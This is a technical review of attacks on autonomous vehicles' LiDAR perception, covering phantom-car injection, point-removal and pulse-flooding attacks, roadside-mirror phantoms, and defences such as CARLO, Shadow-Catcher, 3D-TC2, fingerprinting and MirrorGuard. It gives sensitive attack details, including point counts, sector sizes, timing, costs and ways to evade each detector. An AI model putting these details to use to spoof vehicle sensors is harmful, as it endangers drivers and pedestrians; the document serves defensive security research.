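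Sun and colleagues found a more general cause, which affected three differently designed models: Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN. A car that is far away, or partly hidden behind another car, returns few points, and the models learn to recognise it anyway. Sun and colleagues took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant cars from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, and moved them to a spot 5 to 8 m ahead with nothing in between. All three models still detected every car, with almost unchanged confidence, and one set of only 38 points fooled all three. A real car 6 m away would return many more points unless something was hiding part of it, but the models did not take this into account.

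An attacker can therefore imitate a partly hidden car without knowing the model. Over about 15,000 KITTI scans, attacks with more than 60 points succeeded over 80% of the time on all three models. Training the models on examples of the attack helped only a little. It reduced the success rate against PointPillars from 83.6% to 70.1%, but made detection of hard-to-see real cars more than 10% worse. Nearly all of these attacks were digital. Sun and colleagues programmed only two patterns, of 140 and 47 points, into a real laser, and these succeeded 75% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

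### CARLO: does light pass through the car?

Sun and colleagues built a detector, CARLO, that uses the fact that a real car blocks light, which the models did not use. CARLO takes the LiDAR scan and the model's boxes, and applies up to two tests to each box.

The free-space test divides the box into cells 25 cm wide. Every laser point shows that the straight line from the sensor to that point is empty, so CARLO marks the cells along the line as free. It then calculates

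f = free cells in the box / all cells in the box.

The near side of a real car stops the light, so most cells behind it stay unmarked. A fake car of 60 points lets most of the light through, so *f* is high. On the KITTI training scans, the values of *f* for real and fake cars did not overlap, even when Sun and colleagues allowed for badly fitting boxes. But tracing all the lines took about 100 ms per car.

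The second test is a shortcut that only counts points. It looks at the wedge of space that the box covers as seen from the sensor, and calculates

g = points behind the box / all points in the wedge.

This test takes about 5 ms, but returns from the road surface make real and fake cars harder to tell apart. CARLO therefore runs this quick test first, uses it to decide the clear cases, and passes the doubtful ones to the free-space test. The average time is 8.5 ms per car.

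CARLO cut the success rate of 200-point attacks from over 95% to below 9.5%, and the average success rate over all attack sizes was about 5.5%. Its recall was about 95% and its precision at least 99.5%. If each test scan contained one fake car, 1,000 scans would produce roughly 950 correct alarms and up to five false ones, or at most one false alarm every 20 seconds at 10 scans a second. Sun and colleagues found that all the wrongly rejected cars were at least 40 m away, where they would not affect the autonomous vehicle's immediate driving. CARLO also removed some of the models' ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed detected as a car.

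CARLO assumes that a real object is solid and close enough for the laser points to cover it densely. Glass weakens the first assumption, because a pulse that passes through a car's windows marks cells inside the box as free. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) lists transparent materials among the things a LiDAR can miss. The second assumption is weaker for distant objects. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested CARLO on phantoms farther from the car and found that it did little better than random guessing on a phantom of 200 points at 30 m.

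CARLO has trouble telling real small objects from fake ones, even at close range. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) ran CARLO on pedestrians 6 m away. The values of *g* for real and fake pedestrians overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. The free-space test could not resolve these cases, because a pedestrian's box is so small that even 60 points fill most of it, and *f* was zero for most real and most fake pedestrians.

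Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about CARLO. The optimised attack from 2019 succeeded less than 5% of the time against Apollo 5.0 protected by CARLO. They then added a second goal to the attack, shrinking the box around the phantom, which would leave fewer free cells. This failed too, but the attack could only move the points as a group, which hardly changes the size of the box. An attacker who can place points individually would have more ways to shrink it.

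The later critics found that an attacker can make CARLO reject a real car as fake. They added 200 random points behind the car, which raises *g*. This worked better on distant cars, which return fewer points. With the 200 points added, a car with 2,000 points would still account for 91% of the points in the wedge, while a car with 117 points would account for only 37%. If the detector deletes whatever it rejects, the attacker can use it to hide a real car.

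In the same study, Sun and colleagues proposed sequential view fusion, which makes the model harder to fool but raises no alarm. An extra network processes the scan from the sensor's viewpoint, where gaps in a fake car are easier to see, and estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. The object detector then uses these probabilities along with the points. Average attack success fell to about 2.3%, but developers have to retrain the model, and its accuracy on real cars dropped slightly.

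### Shadow-Catcher: is there ground where the shadow should be?

A solid object also hides the road behind it. Hau and colleagues examined 607 objects in 120 KITTI scenes and found a recognisable empty region, or shadow, behind 597 of them. Their detector, Shadow-Catcher, predicts where this region should be and checks it for points.

The length of the shadow follows from similar triangles. For a sensor at height *H* and an object of height *h* whose far edge is at distance *d*, the shadow behind the object has length

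l = d·h/(H − h).

If a sensor is 1.8 m above the road and a box 1.5 m high is 10 m away, the line of sight over the top of the box drops 0.3 m in the first 10 m. It drops the remaining 1.5 m over the next 50 m, which matches the formula (10 × 1.5/0.3 = 50). A real box would therefore hide the ground from 10 m to 60 m, so ground returns from that strip are evidence that the box isn't there.

The shadow's length is sensitive to the object's height. If the box were 1.4 m high, the shadow would be 35 m long instead of 50 m. An object as tall as the sensor hides the ground behind it all the way to the horizon, so Shadow-Catcher needs a maximum shadow length.

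Injected points do create some shadow, because the sensor normally keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse, so every false point replaces a real one farther away. An attacker with enough points could remove all the real points from the ground behind the phantom. To find out how many points this would take, Hau and colleagues calculated the average number of returns at different distances in KITTI, a dataset recorded with a 64-laser sensor.

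| Distance from sensor | Ground, patch of 2 m × 2 m | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 859 | 2,040 | 455 |
| 10–15 m | 288 | 865 | 207 |
| 15–20 m | 196 | 405 | 99 |
| 20–25 m | 103 | 208 | 62 |
| 25–30 m | 73 | 117 | 42 |
| 45–50 m | 10 | 36 | 16 |

At 5 to 10 m, 200 points are far too few to imitate a car or clear the ground behind it, but at 15 to 20 m they are enough to clear a whole patch. Hau and colleagues therefore claim that Shadow-Catcher is effective only up to 10 m, where a phantom is most likely to cause sudden braking.

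Shadow-Catcher examines only the lowest 20 cm above the road, because branches and signs often put points higher up. Real shadows also contain stray points, especially near their edges, so an object does not fail the test just because its shadow isn't empty. Each point receives a weight that is highest directly behind the object on the centre line and falls exponentially towards the sides and the far end. If *w* is the average weight of the points in the shadow and *m* the smallest possible weight, then

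score = (w − m)/(1 − m).

A score above 0.2 marks the shadow as anomalous. Because the score is an average, one false point in the worst place can raise an otherwise empty shadow's score above 0.2. An attacker could use this to make a real pedestrian look fake.

To guard against that, a second stage groups neighbouring points in an anomalous shadow into clusters and passes the number of clusters and their average size to a trained classifier. The ground behind a phantom produces many dense clusters, while a few points injected behind a real object produce hardly any. The classifier separated the shadows of fake and real objects with about 96% accuracy.

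Hau and colleagues tested the first stage on 600 altered KITTI scenes. They took the points of real cars, pedestrians and cyclists, thinned them to 200 or fewer, placed them 5 to 8 m ahead and deleted the returns behind them. Recall was 94% and the false positive rate was 6.9%. The boxes came from KITTI's labels, so these figures leave out the errors a real object detector would make in placing them. Even without those errors, a vehicle tracking 20 real objects would wrongly flag more than one shadow per scan on average as anomalous, and would depend on the second stage to correct these mistakes.

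Shadow-Catcher took 3 to 21 ms per object on average, with real objects at the lower end. Twenty real cars, processed one after another, would take about 88 ms of the 100 ms between scans. Hau and colleagues claim that Shadow-Catcher is 2.17 times as fast as earlier work, but they compare it with the 100 ms that CARLO's free-space test takes on its own. CARLO takes 8.5 ms on average, which is within Shadow-Catcher's range.

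Shadow-Catcher assumes that the road is flat and reflects enough light for the sensor to detect it. Most of the phantoms it missed stood where the sensor had recorded no ground, so the predicted shadow contained no ground points that would have exposed them. The crest of a hill has the same effect because it hides the road beyond it. A road that rises by 3 cm per metre behind the 1.5 m box causes the opposite error, making a real object look like a phantom. The line of sight over the box meets the ground after 25 m instead of 50 m, so ordinary road surface appears in the second half of the predicted shadow. The weights reduce the effect of these distant points but do not remove it.

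Hau and colleagues trace their false positives to larger objects behind the real one, whose points fall inside its shadow. They expect little harm, because the vehicle still accepts the larger object. Windows also cause false alarms by letting pulses into the shadow. In the example above, a pulse that passes through a car's windows at a height of 1.2 m reaches the road 30 m from the sensor, well inside the strip that should be empty.

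The adaptive attacker in Hau and colleagues' tests knew the whole detector and tried to make it reject a real object. If the object's shadow started empty, the attacker had to inject at least 200 points, the most that anyone had then demonstrated. About 86% of real shadows contained no clusters. The others already held some, so an attacker might need fewer points there. Hau and colleagues did not test the simpler option of placing a phantom where the sensor sees no ground, although their missed detections suggest it. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) later used shadows instead to find real objects that the model had failed to report.

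### Where was the car a moment ago?

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher both judge a single scan, but a real car should also appear in earlier scans. If it is 6 m away and the gap is closing at 20 m/s, it was 8 m away in the previous scan and 10 m away in the one before. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) presents 3D-TC2, a detector that uses this motion to predict which objects the scan should contain and compares them with the ones the model has detected.

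The prototype had a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91% on fake cars. It processed 41 scans a second, or about 24 ms per scan, which is fast enough for a sensor that delivers ten scans a second. Its processing time does not grow with each additional box, unlike that of CARLO and Shadow-Catcher.

ADoPT, a later detector, also compares successive scans, but it tracks clusters of points instead of the model's boxes. The boxes around sparse objects are often inaccurate, and a badly placed box can make an object appear to move implausibly.

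Both methods assume that real objects were visible in earlier scans, but many objects in a city weren't. A child who steps out from behind a parked van is already close when first scanned, and so is a car that comes out of a driveway. A detector that treats every sudden arrival as an attack would raise false alarms when braking is most urgent. Distant objects are also difficult, because a car with 30 or 40 points can drop out of one scan and return in the next.

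An attacker who keeps the laser on target can also make the false car appear in consecutive scans, giving it a record of past motion. The 3D-TC2 paper leaves such attacks to future work, so its 91% recall is little evidence of how well the method would detect them. These attacks are also more practical. The moving phantom that Zhang and colleagues describe would look normal to a detector that checks only whether the motion is continuous.

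### Are the points too bright?

Each LiDAR point also has a brightness value, which the detectors above do not use. An ordinary echo is weak because a surface scatters the light in all directions, whereas an attacker's laser shines straight at the sensor. The 60 reliable points in the experiments by Cao and colleagues were also the ones with high brightness values.

*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses this difference and flags an object when a large share of its returns is bright. The detector needs only a count of bright points in each box, so it should take little computation. It assumes that real objects contain few bright points. Number plates, road signs and high-visibility clothing are exceptions, because they are designed to send light back to its source. On a distant car with a few dozen points, the number plate and rear reflectors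 could account for a noticeable share of them.

An attacker could reduce the laser's power until the false points match a car's usual brightness. But Cao and colleagues found that weaker pulses were less stable, so the phantom might lose points it needs. A phantom made by a mirror avoids this problem because it is already dimmer than a real object. The brightness test misses it, and Bouferroum and colleagues argue that the occlusion, shadow and motion checks can't identify it either.

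### Detection work in 2025 and 2026

The results for CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, including the recall figures of 94% and 95%, depend on an attacker who can inject at most 200 points, and that limit is out of date. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on LiDAR perception, cites experiments that injected thousands of points per scan, enough to form object-like shapes. Sun and colleagues had warned that about 1,500 well-placed points would make a phantom indistinguishable from a real car, and thought emergency braking would be the safer response in that case. Hau and colleagues accepted that no defence would work against an attacker who matched the sensor's density.

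The attack remains difficult in traffic even when an attacker can inject more points. Zhang and colleagues count narrow injection angles and improved sensors among the main obstacles. According to Bouferroum and colleagues, newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses and mark them, which makes synchronised injection impractical. Software detection is therefore mainly useful for older sensors with a fixed firing pattern, and an owner can add the detectors without replacing hardware.

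It is also uncertain how well any of these detectors would recognise a real laser attack. Sun and colleagues tested CARLO on points copied from real cars or generated from a computer model of a car, and Hau and colleagues built their phantoms from thinned-out recordings of real objects. The *ATLAS* benchmark assumes a laser at the roadside, and its attacks extend over time, which addresses the gap that 3D-TC2 left open. But its injection and removal attacks are also simulated, so good results on it would only show that a detector works against simulated attacks.

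Real injected points are less regular than simulated ones. Sun and colleagues could control their position only to within about 10 cm, and Cao and colleagues lost about 40 of their 100 points to instability. These irregularities might make a phantom easier to detect, because its surface would be ragged and would change from scan to scan. They might also cause errors in a detector whose thresholds come from clean simulated examples. Only tests on recorded attacks can show which effect is stronger.

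Some recent work uses injected pulses to falsify a machine's estimate of its own position, rather than to create false objects. Many robots and vehicles use SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which finds the machine's position by matching each LiDAR scan to the surroundings. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) disturb this matching by injecting moving patterns of points, and report success in real urban areas and indoor spaces where earlier attacks often failed. Their detector, ISD-SLAM, compares the SLAM estimate with dead reckoning, which estimates the machine's movement from its inertial sensors alone. They report that it detects the attack accurately and reduces the resulting position error. Laser light can't alter the inertial readings, so the check does not depend on how many points the attacker injects. But it would not detect a phantom car that leaves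 the estimated position unchanged.

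## LiDAR: real objects deleted, and sensors that reject foreign pulses

Injected laser light can also make a real car or pedestrian vanish from the LiDAR data, so the vehicle has no reason to brake. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes this as more dangerous than creating a phantom object, which causes unnecessary braking, because deleting a real object is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

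### How a false echo deletes a real one

An attacker can hide an object by fooling the learned model that detects it. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) assumed an attacker who could inject up to 200 points, and used them to shift an object's points out of its bounding box until the model no longer detected the object. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) removed the points before any model received them.

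Their attack combines two ordinary features of spinning LiDARs. A single pulse can produce several echoes, for instance from a window and from the wall behind it, and by default the sensor keeps only the strongest. Echoes from very close range are unreliable, so the sensor, the driver program that passes on its data and the driving system each discard echoes from below a minimum distance. The effective minimum is the largest of the three, which for the Velodyne VLP-16 is 40 cm with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and 90 cm with Apollo.

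The attacker sends a strong pulse that seems to come from inside this zone. The sensor keeps it and drops the weaker echo from the pedestrian. The filter then discards the false echo as too close, so neither echo reaches the perception stack. Recording two echoes per pulse did not help in a test with a traffic cone, because the false echoes were so strong that the real ones were still missing.

Deleting a real object takes less precision than faking a car, since the false points don't have to form a shape. Cao and colleagues removed every point across a sector of up to 45°, or about 3,600 points. In recorded KITTI scans, removing all of a pedestrian's points took a sector of 8°, and removing all of a car's took 24°. Apollo stopped detecting them at narrower sectors of 3° for the pedestrian and 15° for the car.

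Adding a camera gave little protection. Three models that fuse camera and LiDAR data detected between 63% and 80% of the pedestrians without an attack, but each detected only 4% when a 4° sector was removed. Autoware's fusion, for example, confirms an obstacle only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half, so it does not confirm a pedestrian whom only the camera detects.

In a simulator, Apollo drove at up to 32 km/h towards a stationary car or pedestrian. It could hit the obstacle even when the attack hid the obstacle for only 40% of the drive. The simulation assumed that the attack removed every point in its sector. Cao and colleagues also tried the attack on a real car as it drove towards a traffic cone at 5 km/h from 5 m away. They removed at least 90% of the cone's points with a success rate of 92.7%.

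### Why an absence is harder to check

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher test whether a solid object could be inside a box that the model outputs, so they have nothing to test when an attack deletes an object and its box. Missing returns are also normal in LiDAR data. Kim and Kaur point out that a LiDAR treats a missing return as the absence of an object, even if a surface absorbed the pulse, a transparent material let it through or the object was out of range.

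CARLO helped the attacker. When a few points survive the removal, the model sometimes still detects the object, but CARLO classifies the sparse remainder as fake and deletes it. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the attacker had to remove points across a sector of 3.3° on average to hide a pedestrian from PointPillars, but only 2.7° when CARLO was running. The detector by Hau and Demetriou, which uses shadows to find unreported objects, missed every fully deleted object because it needs at least some points in front of each shadow.

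Even without an attack, the three fusion models failed to detect 20% to 37% of the pedestrians in clean scans, although these figures include pedestrians whose boxes were badly placed. An attack detector that raised an alarm whenever an expected pedestrian was not detected would therefore give false alarms almost constantly. Looking for missing points is more promising than looking for missing detections.

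### Looking for the missing ground

A laser beam that points downwards should nearly always produce an echo, from the road or from something on it. If the sensor is 1.8 m above a flat road, a beam 10° below the horizontal reaches the ground after 10 m, and a beam 2° below it after 52 m. When none of the beams in one direction produces an echo, something has absorbed or deflected the light, or someone has removed the echoes.

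Cao and colleagues built a simple detector based on this idea. It calculates the horizontal direction of every point in the scan, sorts the directions and raises an alarm if two neighbours are more than 1° apart. The check takes 7.9 ms per scan and shows which direction the attacker has blanked out.

Their other detector, Fake Shadow Detection, extends Hau and Demetriou's work. It finds the empty regions in the scan and subtracts the shadows that the detected objects should cast. It raises an alarm if more than about 15 cubic metres of shadow remain unexplained. The table shows how the detectors performed in Cao and colleagues' tests.

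| Detector | Test data | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow search by Hau and Demetriou | 80 KITTI samples with objects deleted in software | 0% | 0% |
| Fake Shadow Detection | The same 80 samples and 80 clean ones | 91.2% | 17.5% |
| Gap test | 3,000 scans altered in software and about 7,480 clean ones | 100% | 0.02% |
| Gap test | 611 attacked and 75 clean scans from a real sensor | 100% | 0% |

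At 10 scans a second, this false positive rate produces almost two false alarms a second, which makes Fake Shadow Detection unusable. The gap test is far better, but its 0.02% rate still produces about seven false alarms an hour. The perfect result on the real sensor is weak evidence, because 75 clean scans cover less than eight seconds of driving and are compatible with a true rate of up to 4%. Wet asphalt could also raise the rate because it reflects much of the light away from the sensor.

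The gap test is specific to this attack. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect phantoms or removal attacks on the learned model, because these move or add points without emptying a sector. The test also requires every laser in the sector to return nothing, so it would miss a removal that left the returns from the road in front of the pedestrian intact. The evaluation did not test such an attack.

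### Does the echo belong to the sensor?

Sensor designers can also make false pulses fail by varying the firing times at random, as many newer LiDARs do. An attacker who wants to place an echo within 90 cm of the sensor has to deliver it within 6 ns of the sensor's own pulse, and so has to know when that pulse will come. A false pulse prepared for the predicted time is off by the random delay, so its point appears at the wrong distance. The sensor times echoes from the actual moment of firing, so its own echoes still give the right distance. Manufacturers introduced random timing mainly to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, and some radars vary their signals for similar reasons.

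Random timing protects the sensor by preventing the attacker from controlling where false points appear, but it does not detect the attack. The sensor still records the scattered points and raises no alarm.

Pulse fingerprinting tests each echo. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but researchers believe that the sensor sends pulses in pairs, changes the interval within each pair at random, and accepts an echo only if its interval matches that of the pair it sent. A sensor that reported how many echoes it had rejected could also warn the vehicle of an attack.

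*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested how well these protections work by studying nine commercial LiDARs, three older and six newer. Earlier studies had relied almost entirely on the VLP-16.

On the VLP-16, better optics and electronics allowed the team to inject more than 6,000 points across more than 80°, up from the old limit of 200 points. That is enough to imitate a whole car nearby without exploiting any weakness in the model. The false points were still off by about 10 cm within a scan and by about 35 cm from one scan to the next. At 10 scans a second, a 35 cm jump corresponds to 3.5 m/s, so a phantom parked car would seem to jerk back and forth at a jogging pace, which a motion check might detect.

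The VLP-16 was also the only sensor into which the team could inject a shape of their choice. Another older model fires two lasers at once, so the false points always came in pairs at the same distance. Random timing or fingerprinting made it virtually impossible to synchronise with the newer models.

The team then fired rapid pulses at the newer sensors without trying to synchronise with them. On the four models with random timing in this test, the number of false points ranged from 28 to more than 19,000, partly because some sensors randomise their timing only weakly. A buyer can't learn this from the data sheets, which do not give the firing intervals, so Sato and colleagues had to measure them. The one model with fingerprinting recorded 113 false points.

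### Flooding the sensor with pulses

An attacker can remove an object without controlling where the false points land. Sato and colleagues introduced an attack that sends pulses more often than the sensor fires, so that a false pulse arrives during every measurement in the targeted sector. The real points jump to random distances or land in the zone that the software discards. The attack removed more than 5,000 points from a 10 m by 10 m area, enough to hide five cars.

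Random timing doesn't protect against this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to predict the timing. The first removal attack, from 2017, used a continuous beam in a similar way, but it hid only a metal plate about 40 cm across for less than four seconds. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) concludes from earlier research that existing mitigations do not prevent serious consequences, such as failing to detect pedestrians.

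Fingerprinting resisted the flood much better, and only 2.1% of the false pulses succeeded. These were probably accidental matches. If false pulses arrive at regular intervals and the sensor tolerates a small timing error, the chance of a match is roughly

tolerance / interval between false pulses,

up to a maximum of 1. When the tolerance is a fiftieth of the interval, one false echo in 50 passes. Faster pulses match more often, but they also overheat the attacker's laser and weaken its light, and the sensor then records the stronger real echo.

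Two years later the same group got around this limit (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). They concentrated the pulses on the moments when the sensor scans the target and let the laser cool in between. On three commercial sensors with fingerprinting, they removed more than 96% of the points in a sector 20° wide and 16° high.

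A longer fingerprint would be harder to match by accident. But each additional pulse increases the laser power that reaches people's eyes, and a sensor that uses more of its power for authentication has a shorter range. The researchers therefore consider the simple fingerprints in today's sensors an unavoidable compromise. Their attack needs rough knowledge of the sensor's scanning pattern, which the original flood did not, so fingerprinting has at least made the attack harder.

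### Attacks on moving cars

Until then, nobody had attacked a LiDAR on a vehicle travelling faster than 5 km/h or from more than 15 m away. The difficulty is aiming, because a 1° error at 100 m misses by 1.7 m. An ordinary camera could not find the LiDAR even from 10 m away. But a LiDAR has to emit infrared light to work, so the team could track one from 110 m with an infrared camera.

At 60 km/h, the flooding attack had a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 m away, which the researchers take as its braking distance. A car at that speed travels 8 m during a half-second delay, so one that first detected the obstacle at 20 m would hit it. The version for sensors with fingerprinting succeeded every time until the car was 40 m away. The car then has 20 m, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the obstacle and start braking. The researchers also injected more than 1,000 false points into the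 sensor of a car at 60 km/h.

In a closed-loop test, a vehicle controlled by Autoware failed to detect an SUV-sized object and crashed into a mock parked car. The vehicle used one of the older LiDARs, without random timing or fingerprinting. On their project page, Sato and colleagues say they ran the removal test at 5 km/h to avoid damage, at night and on a private road. The crash therefore shows the driving software's response at walking pace, since the high-speed results cover only the attack's effect on the sensor's data.

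A robotaxi with several LiDARs, cameras and radars would be a harder target. Still, these tests are good evidence that LiDAR attacks are a threat outside the laboratory. The parts of the attack system cost about $2,300, not counting a laptop and laboratory instruments.

### Noise, interrupted tracks and raw signals

The gap test would probably miss a flooding attack, because the attacked sector is full of points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones. That may be true of single points, but the paper also describes the attacked data as nearly random noise. Neighbouring points on a real surface usually lie at similar distances, so a sector where the distance jumps from each point to the next should stand out. Recovering the hidden pedestrian from such data is far harder than detecting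 the noise. Snow, spray and leaves also scatter points, so a test for these jumps would need a measured false positive rate in bad weather before a vehicle could rely on it.

Object tracking can also help detect an attack. If a vehicle has tracked a car for several seconds and the car disappears with nothing blocking the view, an attack is one possible explanation. This works only if the object was visible before the attack began. An attacker who starts at 110 m may hide a parked car before the vehicle begins tracking it.

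Even then, the attack may not hide the parked car in every scan. At 60 km/h, the approach from 110 m to 20 m takes 5.4 seconds, or 54 scans. If the 96% success rate applied to each scan independently, the car would appear in about two of them. A tracker that needs several detections in a row would ignore these brief appearances, but an attack detector could treat them as evidence. It would then have to distinguish them from the flicker of distant objects that return few points. Cao and colleagues measured error rates only for the gap and shadow tests, neither of which uses tracks or noise.

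The sensor holds better evidence in its raw waveform, a record of how the light at its detector rises and falls after each pulse, made before it calculates any points. This waveform can contain the weaker echo that the sensor later drops, as well as the attacker's pulses. Nagata and colleagues describe a detector by Suzuki and colleagues that searches the waveform for signs of an attack, and a defence called DefenSLAM that uses it to remove injected points. They consider the detector effective but impractical for now, because most commercial LiDARs do not give users access to the waveform. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* also uses full waveforms, in an attempt to reconstruct the scene under attack. Vehicle makers could adopt these methods only if sensor manufacturers released the waveform data or built the checks into the sensor.

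*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes "cross-modality" attacks, which use electromagnetic interference instead of light to create false signals in the sensor's circuits. An extra light detector that watches for foreign lasers would not detect this interference. Random timing would not stop continuous interference, for the same reason that it fails against a flood of pulses. A fingerprint check might still reject false signals with the wrong interval, but only if the interference entered the circuit before the check. To find out, a manufacturer would have to test the working sensor with radio interference as well as lasers.

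## LiDAR: a false car made by a roadside mirror

A mirror can make a LiDAR sensor detect a phantom car without the attacker emitting any light. The sensor's own pulses bounce off the mirror to a real object and return by the same route, so randomizing the pulses' timing or giving them fingerprints doesn't protect against the attack. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) made a self-driving test car stop for its own reflection using about $60 worth of mirrors.

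### A copy of the car behind the mirror

A LiDAR calculates distance by assuming that its light went straight out and straight back. Suppose a mirror stands 6 m from the sensor and the reflected ray hits a car after another 5 m. The pulse covers 22 m in total, which takes about 73 ns. The sensor halves this distance and records a point 11 m away in the direction it fired, 5 m behind the mirror. Neighbouring pulses add points in the same way, and the points together form a mirror image of the car where nothing stands.

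The mirror works like a window onto this image, so the sensor can record only the part that appears within the mirror's edges. A mirror that looks 60 cm wide from 6 m away gives a view 0.6 × 11/6 = 1.1 m wide at the phantom's distance of 11 m, so at any moment the phantom is only a slice of a car.

Yahia and colleagues set up their mirror at the corner of an intersection on a closed campus site and drove a Kia Soul with a LiDAR on its roof towards it at 8 km/h. As the car turned, the mirror directed the pulses onto the car's own side. The mirror consisted of two, four or six tiles, each 30 cm square, and the team tried it at three angles. With two tiles, Autoware reported an unknown object. With four tiles, it reported a car with 65% confidence, which rose to 74% with six tiles.

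The researchers then let Autoware drive the car past the six-tile mirror. They report that the car stopped in every successful attack, which leaves open how many attempts failed. With the mirror at 30°, the phantom appeared only a few metres away and the car braked abruptly. At 45° the car stopped partway through the turn, and at 60° it stopped before the turn began. At 60° Autoware labelled the phantom "unknown", but its planner stops for any obstacle in the path.

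A mirror can also hide a real object. In tests with a stationary car, Yahia and colleagues stood a mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 m away, and the cone vanished from the point cloud at every angle they tried. The mirror reflected the LiDAR pulses onto the road in front of it. An upright mirror makes a flat road appear to continue behind it, so Autoware marked the cone's position as free space. The gap test from the previous section would probably miss this, because it looks for directions with no points, and the reflected road produces points in the cone's direction.

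### Checking the phantom with a thermal camera

The phantom car has no body, so it gives off no heat. Yahia and colleagues added a FLIR One thermal camera to their test car and wrote a program to find unusually warm or cool regions. The thermal image showed the same temperature as the ground where the LiDAR had recorded a phantom car. In the traffic cone test, the mirror showed up as a cool rectangle against the warm asphalt.

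These are example images rather than measured error rates, and the researchers list several ways the check could fail. On a hot day, objects and their surroundings can reach similar temperatures. Thermal cameras usually have a lower resolution than ordinary ones, so a small or distant mirror may not show up. Rain or dirt can also cover the lens.

Similar temperatures are a bigger problem for this check than for most uses of a thermal camera, because missing contrast counts as evidence of a phantom. A car that has stood in the shade all day may be as warm as the road around it. A vehicle that deleted every LiDAR object without a thermal outline could delete that car. The type of mirror may also matter. The tests used silver-backed glass, and glass absorbs most of the radiation that a thermal camera detects. Polished metal reflects it, so a metal mirror might show the camera a warm car in the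 same direction as the phantom.

Yahia and colleagues also suggest comparing the LiDAR's objects with those from an ordinary camera because, they say, only the LiDAR detects the phantom. But a mirror reflects visible light too, so a camera near the LiDAR would record the car's reflection inside the mirror's outline, and its object detector might report a car there. The researchers warn that cameras miss real obstacles in the dark, so a rule that rejects every LiDAR object the camera misses would discard correct detections at night.

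### The older detectors on mirror phantoms

Bouferroum and colleagues used 191 mirror phantoms to test the checks designed to detect injected laser pulses. The phantoms came from nine recordings of the attack by Yahia and colleagues.

CARLO's free-space test flagged none of the 191 boxes. When Bouferroum and colleagues enlarged each box to the size of a whole car, it flagged two. CARLO looks for light that passes through the supposed object, but most pulses that enter the mirror's outline end at the phantom. ADoPT, which tracks clusters of points between scans, missed all 191. The phantom is an image of the moving car, so it moves as smoothly as the car.

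Shadow-Catcher flagged phantoms and real vehicles at similar rates, and no setting separated the two groups. At one setting, it raised an alarm on 68.1% of the phantoms and on every simulated real vehicle at comparable distances.

These results apply to each detector's central test, not to the original programs. Bouferroum and colleagues read CARLO's thresholds off published graphs, tried a range of values for an unpublished Shadow-Catcher weight, and gave ADoPT an idealised estimate of motion. They also compared real phantoms with simulated vehicles, because the recordings contained no labelled real vehicles. The complete failure of CARLO and ADoPT is still convincing, because it follows from the way the mirror produces the phantom.

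Brightness is misleading as well, because phantom points are dim. A randomly chosen phantom point is brighter than a randomly chosen other point from the same scans only about 13% of the time. Looking for unusually dark points works better but isn't enough. A threshold that flags 5% of the other points finds 59% of the phantom's points. An average scan in these recordings has about 105,000 points, so this filter would delete more than 5,000 real points per scan, including points on dark asphalt and shaded surfaces.

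### How MirrorGuard decides

Bouferroum and colleagues built MirrorGuard, a detector that first looks for the mirror and then examines what appears behind it. It uses only the LiDAR's points and the vehicle's position, and it removes the false car's points before any other software receives the scan.

MirrorGuard removes the ground from each scan, groups the remaining points into clusters and looks for boards. A board is a thin, flat, nearly upright cluster 2 to 18 m away that is at least three times as bright as other surfaces at its distance. The real mirrors were 4 to 13 times as bright. Other structures also meet these conditions, so finding a board only justifies further checks.

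Any reflection must appear through the board, so the aperture test checks whether at least half of another cluster's points lie within the board's outline as seen from the sensor.

The opacity test then asks whether those points lie beyond the board. For a point at range *r* on a beam that meets the board at range *m*, MirrorGuard calculates

λ = m/r.

A value between 0 and 1 means the board stands between the sensor and the point. In the example above, λ = 6/11 = 0.55, and the point is 5 m behind the board. Light can't pass through a mirror, so the echo must have come by another route. At least half of the cluster's points must pass this test, and none of the points that pass may be more than 19 m behind the board.

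The darkness test divides the cluster's typical brightness by that of other surfaces at a similar distance. The pulse hits the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects a share ρ of the light reduces the echo to ρ² of its normal strength, or 64% if ρ = 0.8. The recorded phantoms were much darker, at 14% to 17% of the brightness of their background. The mirror probably explains only part of this, since car bodies can be dark to a LiDAR whatever their colour. The reflection of a white car reached only 13.5%.

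MirrorGuard normally confirms a phantom only after finding the same cluster in at least four scans, or 0.4 seconds. A very dark cluster needs little more than that, while a brighter one needs a higher score, based on its size, its position behind the board and the number of scans. A separate alarm for small clusters can respond after two scans. Once MirrorGuard has confirmed a phantom, it also removes neighbouring dark points. It predicts the phantom's position so it can keep removing points in scans where the tests briefly fail.

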